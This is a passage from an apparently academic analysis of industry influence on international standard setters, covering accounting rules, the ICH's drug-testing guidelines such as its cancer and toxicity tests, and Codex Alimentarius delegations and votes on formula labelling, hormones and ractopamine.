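Appeals for equal terms with foreign competitors work because they compare one provision at a time. Every set of rules is strict in some places and lenient in others, so a firm or government can find a more lenient foreign rule on the point at issue and ask for it without the stricter ones. Tweedie told the Treasury Committee that standard setters would be "picked off against each other". These appeals are also hard to refuse because they can be justified, as when a bank must record a loss that its competitor can avoid. A board with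 a week to answer cannot work through all the other differences between the two sets of rules.

### Pressure since 2008

The American standard setter eased its own fair value guidance in April 2009, as the DRSC had feared, although the pressure came mainly from Congress. During the 2020 pandemic, Congress let banks postpone a new standard requiring them to record expected loan losses earlier. Bischof and colleagues add that the European Central Bank recommended that banks use the most optimistic scenario when estimating losses. Both pandemic measures changed how banks applied a standard without asking the standard setters to rewrite it.

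In 2021 insurers used the EU's power to adopt accounting standards selectively. The board's new standard for insurance contracts, IFRS 17, required companies to group contracts by year of sale, so that profits on old policies could not hide losses on new ones. Insurers in several continental countries objected that this did not suit policies that share returns between generations of policyholders. The EU endorsed the standard but made the requirement optional for such contracts. The board had declined to grant a general exemption and, unlike in 2008, did not change its standard.

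The United States has a different source of influence, because it sets the terms on which foreign companies may raise money in its markets. Since 2007 it has let them file accounts under the board's standards without restating them under American rules. In September 2025 Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that the United States might review that decision if the board did not receive full and stable funding. He worried that a sister board, which writes sustainability standards, was drawing money and attention away from accounting.

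## Membership records and rule texts at the drug-standards council

European governments changed accounting rules in 2008 by threatening the standard setter from outside. Drug companies did not need to threaten the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for testing medicines, because their associations helped found it. Its membership lists and procedures show which steps required industry's agreement. Researchers have compared its guidelines with earlier national requirements to see whether the rules became stricter or looser.

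### How industry became a founder

*Who's Calling the Tune* (Lexchin 2011), a critical report by a Canadian doctor and professor of health policy, traces the ICH to talks that Japanese regulators held first with American regulators and then with European ones. European drug companies were worried about their access to the American market, the largest in the world. The industry's global federation, the IFPMA, organised three-way meetings that led to the ICH. EFPIA, the association of European drug companies, hosted the first meeting at its Brussels offices in 1990.

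Three of the six founding seats belonged to industry associations, one each for the research-based drug companies of Europe, the United States and Japan. The IFPMA housed the secretariat at its Geneva head office and at first paid for it, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018). Regulators had no forum for discussing the guidelines without industry until they set one up in 2008.

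Banks had to persuade an existing committee to listen to them, whereas drug companies helped decide the purpose of the new drug-standards council, which was mainly to spare companies from repeating similar tests for different regulators. This matters because when a body is set up to remove duplication, its members will spend most of their time considering which tests companies could do without.

Founding members also keep their seats. In 2024 EFPIA still had two permanent representatives on the ICH's management committee, and more than 60 of its experts were serving on working groups. The association of generic drug makers joined only after a reform in 2015, and it has to win election to the management committee. Companies have no seats of their own at Codex, although some of their employees attend as members of national delegations.

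### From topic to guideline

ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* sets out the current procedure.

| Step | What happens | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | The management committee recommends a topic and the assembly decides | Regulators and industry |
| 1 | A working group drafts a technical document | The group's experts, including industry's |
| 2a | Members endorse the technical document | Regulators and industry |
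| 2b | Regulators approve a draft guideline based on it | Regulators |
| 3 | Each region consults the public, and the working group revises the text | The working group |
| 4 | The assembly adopts the guideline | Regulators |
| 5 | National authorities put it into effect | Each regulator |

Industry has most influence over the early steps. A topic that its associations dislike may never reach a working group, and by the time a topic they favour goes to public consultation, their own experts have helped to write the text. Regulators may change the document at step 2b, but doing so would reopen a compromise that their own experts had already accepted. Lall's argument about timing applies here even without private contacts.

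Industry once had more formal power. Wiktorowicz et al. report that regulators and industry used to have equal numbers of votes on the steering committee, which voted on a guideline if consensus failed. By voting together, industry members could deny the regulators a majority, although each regulator still decided whether to adopt the finished text in its own jurisdiction. Industry representatives also chaired some of the committees that wrote the standards.

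After criticism of this arrangement, the steering committee agreed in 2012 to give regulators the final say on guidelines. The 2015 reform made the ICH a legal association under Swiss law, replaced the steering committee with an assembly and a management committee, and opened membership to other countries. It also replaced industry funding with membership fees and wrote the regulators' final say into the voting rules.

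In June 2021 the ICH had 33 observers and 18 members, of which 12 were regulators and six were industry associations. Industry's share of the membership had fallen from a half to a third. The ICH has since admitted more regulators, including those of Mexico, Britain and Argentina. The reform ended industry's power to block a guideline but barely changed its place in the drafting groups.

### Rules before and after

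The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed used documents and many interviews to study how the ICH's early guidelines changed national requirements. They examined side-effect reporting, the number of patients exposed to a drug, cancer tests, and the length of animal toxicity tests. In a 2001 passage that Lexchin quotes, they concluded that the ICH had "consistently concentrated harmonization efforts on lowering regulatory standards" and had missed its chances to raise them.

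The table below covers three of the four areas. Its national figures come from later work by Abraham and a colleague and from *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, and its last column is based on the guidelines.

| Requirement | United States before | Europe before | Japan before | ICH guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year cancer studies in rodents | Rats and mice | Rats and mice | Rats and mice | One species, usually rats, plus a shorter test |
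| Length of treatment that triggers cancer studies | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Long-term toxicity study in non-rodents | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Clinical trials of drugs for chronic conditions | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 300 to 600 patients for 6 months, 100 for a year |

*Transnational pharmacogovernance* gives the ICH's requirements as "6 months" in each case, omitting the nine-month study and the patients treated for a year. It also dates the American changes to 2013, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the guideline on patient numbers as its own in March 1995, in *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety*. These errors make the reductions look larger and later than they were, but the requirements were still reduced.

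#### Cancer tests

Clinical trials are too short to show whether a drug causes cancer, so regulators rely on animal studies. Quick laboratory tests can find chemicals that damage DNA. Other carcinogens promote tumours without damaging DNA, and for decades the main way to find them was to give the drug to rats and mice for most of their lives. The rat and mouse studies together take about three years to plan, run and interpret, and use more than 1,200 animals.

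Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, point out that regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan had used the same standards for these tests since the late 1970s. If so, the wish to avoid duplication cannot explain the change. The one remaining difference was that the FDA asked for cancer studies on drugs that patients would take for three months or more, while the others asked for them only at six months or more. The ICH chose six months, reasoning that a drug prescribed for three months would probably also be taken for six, so this was a small concession.

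The larger change concerned the long mouse study. Industry and the European regulators proposed dropping it, arguing that mouse tumours were a poor guide to the risk to people. The FDA refused on the grounds that a chemical that causes cancer in more than one species is the most likely to threaten humans. According to an ICH paper on later revisions, the proposal lacked support but opened the way to a compromise. Under the 1997 guideline, a company could still run the long mouse study or replace it with a test of about six months on genetically engineered mice, which develop tumours sooner.

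Nobody had yet shown that the new test could identify carcinogens. Regulators left that work to a $35 million programme funded by about thirty companies, mostly drug makers. All nine members of its steering committee came from industry. The organisers did not consult the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, and one of them told Abraham and Ballinger that he considered the agency "political".

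The programme tested 21 chemicals, of which only six were known to cause cancer in people. The results were as follows.

| Chemicals | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Six human carcinogens (32 tests) | 53% |
| Chemicals that cause cancer in rodents but not in people | 82% |
| Chemicals that cause cancer in neither | 100% |

Of the 32 tests on human carcinogens, nine gave wrong results and six gave unclear ones. Abraham and Ballinger argue that industry chose to test so many harmless chemicals because it mainly feared false alarms, which can keep a good drug off the market. A former senior FDA scientist told them that regulators would have chosen a different set. One executive said that a positive result in the new mice "really terrifies much of the pharmaceutical industry", because companies had not yet learned how to explain it away.

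However, the 53% figure makes the new rule look weaker than it is. The guideline never allowed the short mouse test to replace both long studies. An American government institute found that the short test alone missed significantly more known or probable human carcinogens than the two long studies did, but that it did better when combined with a long rat study. But a British expert committee concluded that none of the new mouse models was fit to replace the long mouse study. European and American regulators accepted the programme's favourable reading of the results anyway.

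Companies then favoured the p53 model, which rarely gave a positive result. It was negative for all five drugs submitted to the European regulator by the mid-2000s and for 16 of the 17 submitted to the FDA. Most of those 16 drugs had tested positive both in the standard laboratory tests for DNA damage and in the long rat studies. The regulators responded by recommending 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15. If a drug gives tumours to one animal in ten, a group of 15 will show no tumours about 21% of the time, and a group of 25 about 7% of the time.

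#### Long-term toxicity

Companies also give animals repeated doses for months to find organ damage that builds up slowly. ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998) sets 6 months for rodents and 9 months for other species, usually dogs. Its stated reason is that companies had been running partly duplicate 6-month and 12-month studies to satisfy different regulators.

Regulators from the three regions examined 16 cases in detail, comparing results at 6 and 12 months. In some, the longer study found nothing more, but in several others, damage that had not been visible at 6 months appeared by 12. The regulators judged that a 9-month study would or could have detected it, but could not agree on how much these findings mattered for patients.

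Nine months was therefore a compromise between two existing rules, and the regulators had looked at evidence before choosing it. But European law continued to accept six months, so the American and Japanese requirement fell by a quarter while the European minimum stayed at six months. Regulators had just seen six-month studies miss damage, which was a good reason to raise the European minimum. This case supports Abraham and Reed's complaint about missed opportunities better than their cancer example does.

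#### Patients before approval

The third guideline covers drugs that patients take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. ICH recommended in 1994 that 300 to 600 patients should normally take such a drug for six months, and 100 for at least a year. It expected about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total, including those treated briefly.

These numbers limit what a company can discover about a drug before it goes on sale. The table shows the chance that a side effect will not appear in any patient.

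| Share of patients who suffer the side effect | 100 patients | 300 patients | 600 patients | 1,500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 22% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 55% | 22% |

A serious effect that appears only after several months and harms one patient in 200 would more likely than not go unnoticed in the one-year group. Even if one case occurred, it might not raise suspicion, because patients also fall ill for other reasons.

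It is harder to say whether the ICH lowered the standard here, because the earlier national figures are for the length of trials and the guideline sets numbers of patients. If the FDA had expected most patients to stay in a trial for a year, the guideline's figure of 100 was a large reduction. Of 84 medicines for long-term use that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010, about a fifth fell short of the recommended numbers, even with the total set at 1,000 patients instead of 1,500.

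### Speed and progress

In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* (2002), Abraham and Reed argue that regulators and companies justified lower testing standards by describing them as scientific progress that would bring patients better drugs sooner. An IFPMA official told them that this promise was the main reason regulators could justify the time and cost of taking part. In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), they ask whether changes to cancer tests served drug safety or only the efficiency of companies and regulators, and conclude that faster development came at the expense of safety standards.

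By industry estimates, the short mouse test saved about $750,000 per drug, which is small compared with the cost of developing a medicine. But a successful drug that reached the market a year earlier could earn its maker up to a billion dollars more before its patent expired.

Abraham and Ballinger use the term "boundary-work" for the way people decide which questions count as science and which as politics. Deciding how many carcinogens a test may miss in return for fewer false alarms is partly a choice about whose interests come first. Once the ICH had classed that choice as technical, industry scientists could help make it, and the organisers could leave out the WHO's agency on the grounds that it was political.

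Abraham (2004), in *Pharmaceuticals, the state and the global harmonisation process*, adds that regulators had come to see keeping their own drug industries competitive as their main job. If he is right, companies did not need to win many arguments at the ICH, because the officials governments sent already shared much of the companies' aim. That is closer to the state-interest explanation of the Basel accords than to capture by persuasion.

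The promise of better drugs has largely not been met. Lexchin cites the French bulletin *Prescrire*, which reviewed nearly 1,000 new drugs and new uses of older drugs between 2000 and 2009. It classed 2 as major advances and another 18 as important ones with limitations. This shows that shorter approval times did not bring many better medicines, but Lexchin gives no comparable count from before 1990, and the ICH had little control over what companies chose to develop.

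### The case for fewer tests

Defenders of the ICH can point to its decision to drop a test that was not worth keeping. Companies used to give animals a single large dose of a new drug to find out how much would kill them. NC3Rs, the British centre for reducing animal experiments, worked with AstraZeneca and 17 other companies to pool their results. The data showed that the test was of little use for finding organ damage or choosing later doses, and the ICH dropped the requirement in 2009. Companies saved money, but it would be odd to call this capture, since the data showed no loss to the public and animals were spared the test.

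The latest change to the cancer guideline also rests on better evidence than the 1997 change. From 2013 companies sent regulators their predictions of whether a two-year rat study would add anything, and this time each regulator checked the predictions independently. The final version lets a company leave out the rat study if other evidence is strong enough, although it will usually still need a mouse study, according to Citeline's *ICH Finalizes Guide To Cutting Down On Rat Carcinogenicity Studies* and the guideline's text. *Reducing animal use in carcinogenicity testing* (Van der Laan and Manuppello, 2024) argues that the change will spare animals prolonged distress and shorten the wait for patients. Companies will also wait less, and the trade press described the draft mainly in those terms, as in *To speed drug development, ICH proposes reducing rat carcinogenicity testing* (Eglovitch,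 2021).

Patients benefit from earlier access to useful drugs. Japanese patients once waited an average of three years for a medicine after its approval in Europe or the United States, an industry executive told The Medicine Maker. But the Japanese government started measures to cut this delay in the mid-2000s, about fifteen years after the ICH began, so common guidelines were evidently not enough.

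Regulators also kept the power to refuse, and sometimes used it. The FDA would not accept cancer tests in a single species, and it still requires companies to report all adverse events, whereas the ICH standard covers only those that someone suspects the drug of causing. These cases show that industry did not simply dictate the rules, but also that the outcome depended heavily on the FDA, since the Europeans would have dropped the mouse tests without a replacement.

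### Looking for harm to patients

Comparing rule texts can establish that a requirement was dropped, but not whether it was worth keeping, because a captured regulator and a sensible one would both abolish a useless test. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether patients came to more harm under the new rules.

Abraham and Ballinger come closest to showing harm. They found that the new p53 test probably missed carcinogens, but they do not identify patients who developed cancer as a result. The long rat study had found tumours with most of the drugs that the p53 test cleared, and the danger was that a company would use the p53 result to argue that those tumours did not matter. The p53 test may also have prevented some harm, because the one drug with a positive result left the market.

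The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) shows how much even the older rules could miss. The trial that led Merck to withdraw it in 2004 recorded about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events a year for every 100 patients on the drug, compared with 0.8 on a placebo. In the ICH's group of 100 patients treated for a year, that difference amounts to less than one extra case. A company would have needed a far larger trial to detect it, whether patients took the drug for six months or twelve.

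A before-and-after comparison of drug injuries would be hard to interpret. Drug-induced cancers can take decades to appear, and during the 1990s governments were also speeding up approvals and charging companies fees to pay for reviews. Those changes could explain any rise in harm, and better monitoring could make harm appear to rise when it had not. Abraham and Reed's claim that risks to public health were "likely to increase" is therefore a prediction from the rules, which neither they nor the ICH's defenders have tested against patient outcomes.

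### Absent groups and countries without a seat

Generic drug makers, patient and consumer groups, professional associations and the governments of developing countries were not part of the original ICH. The WHO attended as an observer. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) described harmonisation as a policy that industrialised countries put forward while no effective international rules held drug companies to account. Generic drug makers and several middle-income countries have since joined, but the 2021 list of members included no patient group.

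Countries beyond the founders also adopted the guidelines, including Brazil, Singapore, South Africa, Mexico and Ghana, according to Wiktorowicz and colleagues. Canada adopted 16 between 1993 and 1999, while it was only an observer with no vote. Before the ICH, it required 18 months of long-term toxicity testing, which it then cut to six. Lexchin found that Health Canada, the country's regulator, posted the drafts on its website for comment but held no public meetings, and apparently did not study how the guidelines would affect Canadian regulation.

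Australia's regulator, the TGA, adopted the guideline on patient numbers but rejected its section on supplementary data, and told companies to submit all their safety data at the start. A smaller regulator can be this selective if it has the staff to judge each guideline. A regulator without that staff has good reason to copy the text, since companies will have designed their studies to meet it anyway. This gives the founders influence over countries they never had to persuade.

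### The good clinical practice guideline

The ICH's most widely used guideline, E6 on good clinical practice, has been criticized for a different reason, that it is too demanding. It dates from 1996 and sets standards for designing, running, recording and reporting trials on people. The ICH wrote it for trials that companies submit to regulators, but added that its principles may also apply to other clinical research.

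Academic researchers run many trials that no company would pay for, such as comparisons of old, cheap drugs. *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* (McMahon, Conway and colleagues, 2009) argued that E6 did not suit most non-commercial research and that applying it in Europe was damaging both research and patients. It also noted that British regulators had conceded E6 was not usually legally binding. *Stakeholders' views on the most and least helpful aspects* lists other published criticisms of E6, including inflexibility, difficulty in poorer countries, and a lack of openness about who wrote it.

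This resembles the second benefit that Stigler described, in which a demanding rule hurts those with fewer resources than the incumbents. Large drug companies have whole departments to handle the paperwork, which university hospitals lack. But there is no evidence that companies wanted the guideline for that reason, and they bear its costs too. National rules added to the burden. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients*, a German account, attributes the burden to an EU directive and changes in hospital financing as well as the guideline. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* attributes it to people who interpret E6 too strictly, and adds that the contract firms that run trials have little interest in simplifying them.

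The ICH consulted more widely when it began to revise E6. The European Medicines Agency reports that it held a workshop on the planned revision for patients, consumers and health professionals in June 2020. The ICH adopted the new version in January 2025, which allows more room to match paperwork to the risks of each trial. *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, published the same month, expressed doubt about how much the new version would reduce bureaucracy.

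## Attendance counts and votes at Codex Alimentarius

Unlike the drug-standards council, which gives industry associations full membership, Codex allows only governments and the European Union to vote. Food companies take part as members of government delegations or as observers without a vote. Codex publishes a list of participants after each meeting, so researchers can count how many came from industry, but they have found it much harder to show that industry participants changed a standard.

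### Seats in delegations and among observers

Each government chooses its own delegation and may include company employees, consumer advocates or academics. Company staff usually join as technical advisers, which lets them comment on their country's position before the meeting and hear the delegation's private discussions. Anyone standing in for the country's representative may also cast its vote, according to *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021).

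Belgium's delegation to the commission's 1993 session included officials from the health and economics ministries, the secretary-general of the country's brewers' confederation and a representative of Nestlé's coordination centre, according to the participants' list that FAO published.

A trade association can also apply for observer status in its own name. Observers cannot vote, but in a committee that works by consensus, an observer that persuades several delegations can still affect the result.

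Companies can take part through observer organisations and national delegations at the same time. International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), which represents the makers of baby food, is an observer, and its people have also sat in the Swiss, Moroccan and Philippine delegations. ISDI is a federation of 22 associations. In 2020, Nestlé belonged to all of them, Abbott to 19 and Danone to 17.

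### Industry's share of the seats since 1989

In 1993 Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang published *Cracking the Codex*, a report for Britain's National Food Alliance that 47 public interest groups endorsed. It covered every Codex committee that met between 1989 and 1991. Avery (1993) summarised the results in *Diet for a Corporate Planet*. Industry supplied 81% of the non-governmental members of national delegations, and public interest groups supplied 1%. These percentages exclude officials, who were most of the delegates. Industry made up 26% of all participants.

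Industry's share was higher on some committees, at 41% on food additives and contaminants and 47% on nutrition and special dietary foods. Two meetings on pesticide residues drew 387 people, of whom a third came from industry and three people came from public interest groups. Across all the committees, 660 industry representatives attended, about two-thirds of them (445) as members of national delegations. Nestlé had 30 experts in national delegations, while only 22 of the 105 participating countries sent more than 30 people.

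A Nestlé spokesperson answered that it was "perfectly logical" for governments to ask the world's largest food company for help. Marvin Norcross, the official who led the American delegation on veterinary drugs, said scientists joined American delegations for their expertise and "just happen to be from industry". Neither explained why governments brought so few experts from outside industry.

The later counts are academic studies of single committees. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) covers the labelling committee from 2016 to 2023, when it was writing guidelines on front-of-pack labels, which are simplified nutrition labels such as warnings that a food is high in sugar. The 2021 study covers the nutrition committee from 2015 to 2019. The table shows who sat in national delegations.

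| Member of a national delegation | Nutrition committee, 2015–2019 | Labelling committee, 2016–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries other than health | 37.2% | 59.8% |
| Food industry | 28.5% | 16.1% |
| Health ministries | 21.9% | 13.5% |
| Academics, embassy staff and others | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Consumer and public health groups | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Industry's share was much larger among observers, at 70.8% on the nutrition committee and 84.2% on the labelling committee. Over a longer period, from 2009 to 2019, 67 observer organisations took part in the nutrition committee's review of its standard for follow-up formula, the milk sold for children over six months. Forty of them, about 60%, were business associations. Industry's share of people is higher than its share of organisations partly because business associations can afford to send more people.

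On average, 29 of the roughly 61 country delegations at labelling meetings (47.9%) came from high-income countries. Three came from low-income countries, although about one country in seven is low-income. Travel costs explain only some of this. When the labelling committee met online in 2021, attendance rose by about half for most groups but not for consumer and public health groups. Interviewees in *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* (Thow, Jones and colleagues, 2019) gave another explanation, that many public health researchers did not know Codex was discussing labels.

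The nutrition committee is the only case where old and new figures can be compared. Industry supplied 741 of the 1,706 delegates and observers who attended between 2015 and 2019, or 43%, slightly less than the 47% reported in *Cracking the Codex*. Industry's share was already very large before Codex standards gained force in trade law, and it seems not to have grown since.

Even a careful count can miss industry staff. In 2019, Vietnam's delegation to the nutrition committee listed 11 of its 21 members without an employer. Boatwright and colleagues searched the internet and identified five of the 11 as industry staff, which brought the industry total to 12. Some industry associations also have names that make them sound like health or breastfeeding groups.

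### What the formula makers won and lost

The formula study goes beyond counting by following three disputes through the committee's papers from 2015 to 2019 and comparing what each side asked for with what the committee agreed. The WHO, which opposes much of the marketing of these products, paid for the study, and the researchers decided which arguments to class as commercial and which as serving health.

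The fiercest dispute was about cross-promotion, the use of one product to advertise another. Helen Keller International, a health charity, described how manufacturers put a number 1 on infant formula, a 2 on milk for babies of 6 to 12 months and a 3 on toddler milk, in similar packaging. Where the law bans advertising infant formula, an advertisement for the toddler milk can promote the formula too. The committee had agreed to a sentence prohibiting cross-promotion on labels. The United States objected that Codex had no definition of the term, and ISDI said that rules about text, images and colours were too subjective.

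In 2019 the labelling committee agreed that the term had no clear definition, and Australia proposed other wording. Eleven delegations that had supported the ban, including Burkina Faso, Mali, Kenya and Norway, then accepted the removal of the term "in the spirit of compromise". Industry had sought the removal, but the new text kept part of the ban, barring milk for babies aged 6 to 12 months from carrying images, words or numbers that promoted other products.

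For toddler milk, by contrast, the committee banned added sucrose and fructose over the objections of ISDI, the United States, Australia and others, who argued that no science supported the ban and that "sweet-tasting" was too vague to enforce. It also capped all other carbohydrates except lactose, the sugar in milk, at 2.5 grams per 100 kilocalories. For the younger group, it allowed sucrose and fructose if needed, up to 20% of the carbohydrates.

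| Issue | What ISDI or its allies asked for | What the committee had agreed by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The term "cross-promotion" | Remove it | Removed, with some of the substance kept |
| Added sucrose and fructose in toddler milk | Do not prohibit them | Prohibited |
| Minimum protein per 100 kilocalories | 1.65 grams | 1.8 grams |
| Test for milks with less protein | "Scientifically substantiated" | Clinical evaluation, by national or regional authorities |

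Young's finding on Basel II, that businesses have less influence when they disagree with each other, may help to explain this. Dairy companies, which sell protein and lactose, argued for a higher protein minimum than ISDI did, and the International Dairy Federation supported a limit on added sugars other than lactose. The federation and ISDI took the same side on cross-promotion. But three disputes are too few to establish a pattern, and industry groups also lost on clinical evaluation, where there is little sign that they were divided.

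### Did industry seats predict a country's position?

The formula study lists which delegations argued on each side of the labelling dispute and which included industry members. This allows a simple test of whether delegations with industry members tended to take a particular side. The table leaves out Nepal and Tanzania, which the study lists only as having members from public interest groups.

| Delegation | Argued for health | Argued for commerce | Share arguing for commerce |
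|---|---|---|---|
| With industry members | 6 | 15 | 71% |
| Without industry members | 12 | 8 | 40% |

Delegations with industry members were more likely to take the commercial side, but there were many exceptions. Switzerland, Nestlé's home country, drew about 59% of its delegates from business between 2009 and 2019, yet it supported the ban on cross-promotion until the 2019 compromise. The European Union's delegation had no industry members, though France's and Germany's had many, and it argued against citing the World Health Assembly's resolution on marketing. Burkina Faso and Mali, whose delegations included only government officials, conceded in 2019.

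The gap between the rows has another possible cause. Countries that export milk powder and formula have a trade interest in looser labelling rules, and they also have companies to put on their delegations. New Zealand and the United States would probably have argued for commerce even with no company employees in the room. Boatwright and colleagues say that their study does not establish causality. They could not obtain minutes of the meetings, so they do not know what happened in informal talks or how the chair chose the speakers. By Commain's test, the removal of "cross-promotion" was a lobbying success, but nobody has shown that it resulted from influence.

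### Twenty-eight interviews on food labels

Interviews can reveal informal contacts that meeting papers leave out. Between July 2017 and April 2018, Thow and colleagues interviewed 28 people familiar with the labelling talks, from international organisations, campaign groups, universities and six national Codex offices. Sixteen of them worked in public health. The researchers also invited people from the food industry, but none took part.

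All the public health interviewees said that industry strongly influenced Codex decisions, while officials from the national Codex offices said that industry members of delegations had no influence on them. Each group had a reason to give the answer it did, and neither could cite a text as evidence because Codex had barely begun drafting the guidelines.

Several interviewees suggested that companies might exert influence at the national level, before the Codex meeting. National Codex offices usually belong to ministries of industry, trade or agriculture, where companies already have contacts. One campaigner for front-of-pack labels said she had been told to speak to health officials, while the companies opposing her spoke to trade officials. Two interviewees from Latin America described "corrupt approaches" to officials there. Four said companies had told governments that a planned health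 measure would break Codex rules when the legal position was unclear.

One interviewee attributed the choice of Codex over a health body such as the WHO to industry's fear that warning labels might work and so reduce its profits. Thow and colleagues also see signs that the decision moved to a forum friendlier to business. If so, industry's main success came before anyone drafted a guideline. However, the labelling study records that in 2016 an international association of consumer groups asked Codex for a global standard on these labels. *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* explains that public health groups saw an opportunity, because a Codex text would give governments a legitimate basis for their own labels.

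Attendance lists are also more reliable than memory. One interviewee recalled that only two of the 15 observers in the first working group came from outside industry. *Policy implications* counts 20 observers, of whom 14 represented the food industry and four represented consumers or public health. Industry observers were the majority by either count. In 2021 Codex adopted guidelines that do not prescribe one kind of label. This left governments more room than public health groups had feared, though some of those groups wanted stronger support for warning labels.

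### The votes on hormones and ractopamine

The commission voted on a few subjects where it could not reach consensus. Two of the closest votes were about drugs that make farm animals grow faster or leaner.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones in beef, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| Ractopamine in pork and beef, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 |

Both votes were on residue limits, the amount of a drug that may remain in meat. The ractopamine limit for muscle is 10 micrograms per kilogram. Such a limit adds little protection in a country that already permits the drug, but a country that bans it may face the argument that the meat it refuses is safe by the international standard.

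In both votes, the number of abstentions exceeded the winning margin. The hormone limits passed 33–29, so two supporters voting the other way would have produced a tie. The 2012 vote was 69–67, so one switch would have been enough.

Company interests were involved, since the American firm Elanco, then part of the drug maker Eli Lilly, sold ractopamine. The safety assessments behind Codex limits depend heavily on data from manufacturers. A pesticide industry official told Avery that industry provided "almost all the data" for pesticides. The expert committee that judged ractopamine safe relied partly on a study of only six human volunteers. If company data shaped that judgment, industry influenced the outcome well before the vote.

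But the known positions of governments also match their trade interests. The United States, whose large meat industry used these drugs, led the campaign for both limits. Canada and Brazil also supported the ractopamine limit. The European Union, which had banned hormone-treated beef, opposed both limits. China opposed the ractopamine limit, arguing among other things that its people eat pig organs, where residues are higher. The opponents also had producers to protect, since a ban on a drug used abroad keeps out foreign meat. An American official who supported the limits may have been serving the drug maker, the farmers who exported the meat or the country's trade balance, and would have voted the same way in each case.

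Both ballots were secret, so researchers know only the positions that governments stated in debate. They cannot use the votes to compare each government with its own largest firms, as economists did with the leaked Basel positions. The undecided countries are the most interesting because many of them export little meat and had no obvious reason to take either side. It is not known who persuaded them or how.

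Supporters of the limits offered a third explanation, that governments were following the scientific advice. A spokesman for American makers of animal drugs told Avery that Codex standards should rest on science and "not on socio-economic factors". Erik Millstone, a food policy specialist at the University of Sussex, replied that even perfect laboratory data could not settle how much risk is acceptable. This is the same dispute over what counts as science that Abraham and Ballinger found in drug testing. At Codex, the exporters benefited, because European objections about animal welfare and consumers' wishes counted for little once the experts had found the residues safe.

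### What the trade agreement changed

The commission rejected the hormone limits in 1991 and adopted them in July 1995, after the WTO's food-safety agreement took effect that January. Companies wanted the limits in both years, but the agreement made them more valuable to exporting governments by giving Codex standards weight in trade disputes. Those governments' trade interests therefore explain the timing better than any change in the power of firms.

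The Codex standards soon proved useful in a trade dispute. The United States and Canada brought a WTO case against the European ban in 1996, and the appeal judges ruled against the EU in 1998. The EU lost because it had not based its ban on a risk assessment, not simply because the ban was stricter than Codex. The United States then imposed tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, which the EU accepted rather than lift the ban.

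Attendance also grew. Klotz (2018), in a preliminary draft of *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*, counted participants in more than 850 meetings between 1963 and 2015 and reported yearly averages.

| Delegates sent by | Before 1995 | After 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 974 | 2,449 |
| Non-governmental organisations, mostly industry associations | 103 | 366 |
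| Intergovernmental organisations | 27 | 50 |

The number of non-governmental delegates more than tripled, but their share of attendance rose only from about 9% to 13% because governments also sent many more people. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the agreement, since the earlier average reaches back to 1963, when Codex was small, and attendance at some committees began to rise during the trade negotiations that started in 1986. The figures also leave out company staff within national delegations. Industry was unusually well represented on the committee on pesticide residues, where the pesticide makers' federation GIFAP sent an average of ten people, more than any government.

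The two votes also provide some evidence on a problem in the Basel Committee, where one determined member can hold up a text. Under strict unanimity, Codex would have adopted neither limit. Majority voting produced a standard, but the EU and China kept their bans on ractopamine. This supports Hoshi's argument that governments are more likely to apply rules they have agreed to. In late 2023 the commission voted by a clear majority to adopt limits for a similar drug, zilpaterol.

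### Codex's answer and its conflict-of-interest rules

Codex Alimentarius' *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?* responds to the charge of industry influence by saying that observers from industry and consumer groups contribute views and technical knowledge, but members' delegations, nominated by governments, take the final decisions. The British minister Nicholas Soames gave Parliament the same reply in 1993, saying that Codex decisions "are those reached by Governments" (Hansard 1993).

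The reply is correct about formal power and about who is responsible. A government that fills its delegation with company staff has made a choice that its own parliament can question. But the reply assumes that an official is in charge of each delegation, and some delegations have had no official present to make decisions. On the nutrition committee, at least four delegations consisted of one person from the food industry. The labelling study found that Costa Rica, Mozambique and Malaysia had each relied on industry alone to represent them. Costa Rica also co-chaired the working group that drafted the labelling guidelines.

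Codex lets each country decide who may join its delegation, according to a 2024 study by Boatwright and colleagues. Delegates do not have to declare their financial interests to Codex, whereas FAO and WHO apply strict independence rules to the scientists they appoint to assess risks. Governments and observers may also submit research that did not come from those scientists. One such report was presented to the nutrition committee in support of less protein and more carbohydrate in follow-up formula. It had received money from Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other manufacturers, but its disclosure statement declared no conflicts of interest. The committee did not adopt the lower protein figure.

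Food companies have good reason to keep their products free of poison, since sick customers stop buying, but much less reason to want effective warning labels, which discourage people from buying. Thow, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling*, argue that this conflict of interest makes industry's role riskier now that Codex also deals with diet and chronic disease. The rules on who may attend date from when Codex worked mainly on food safety.

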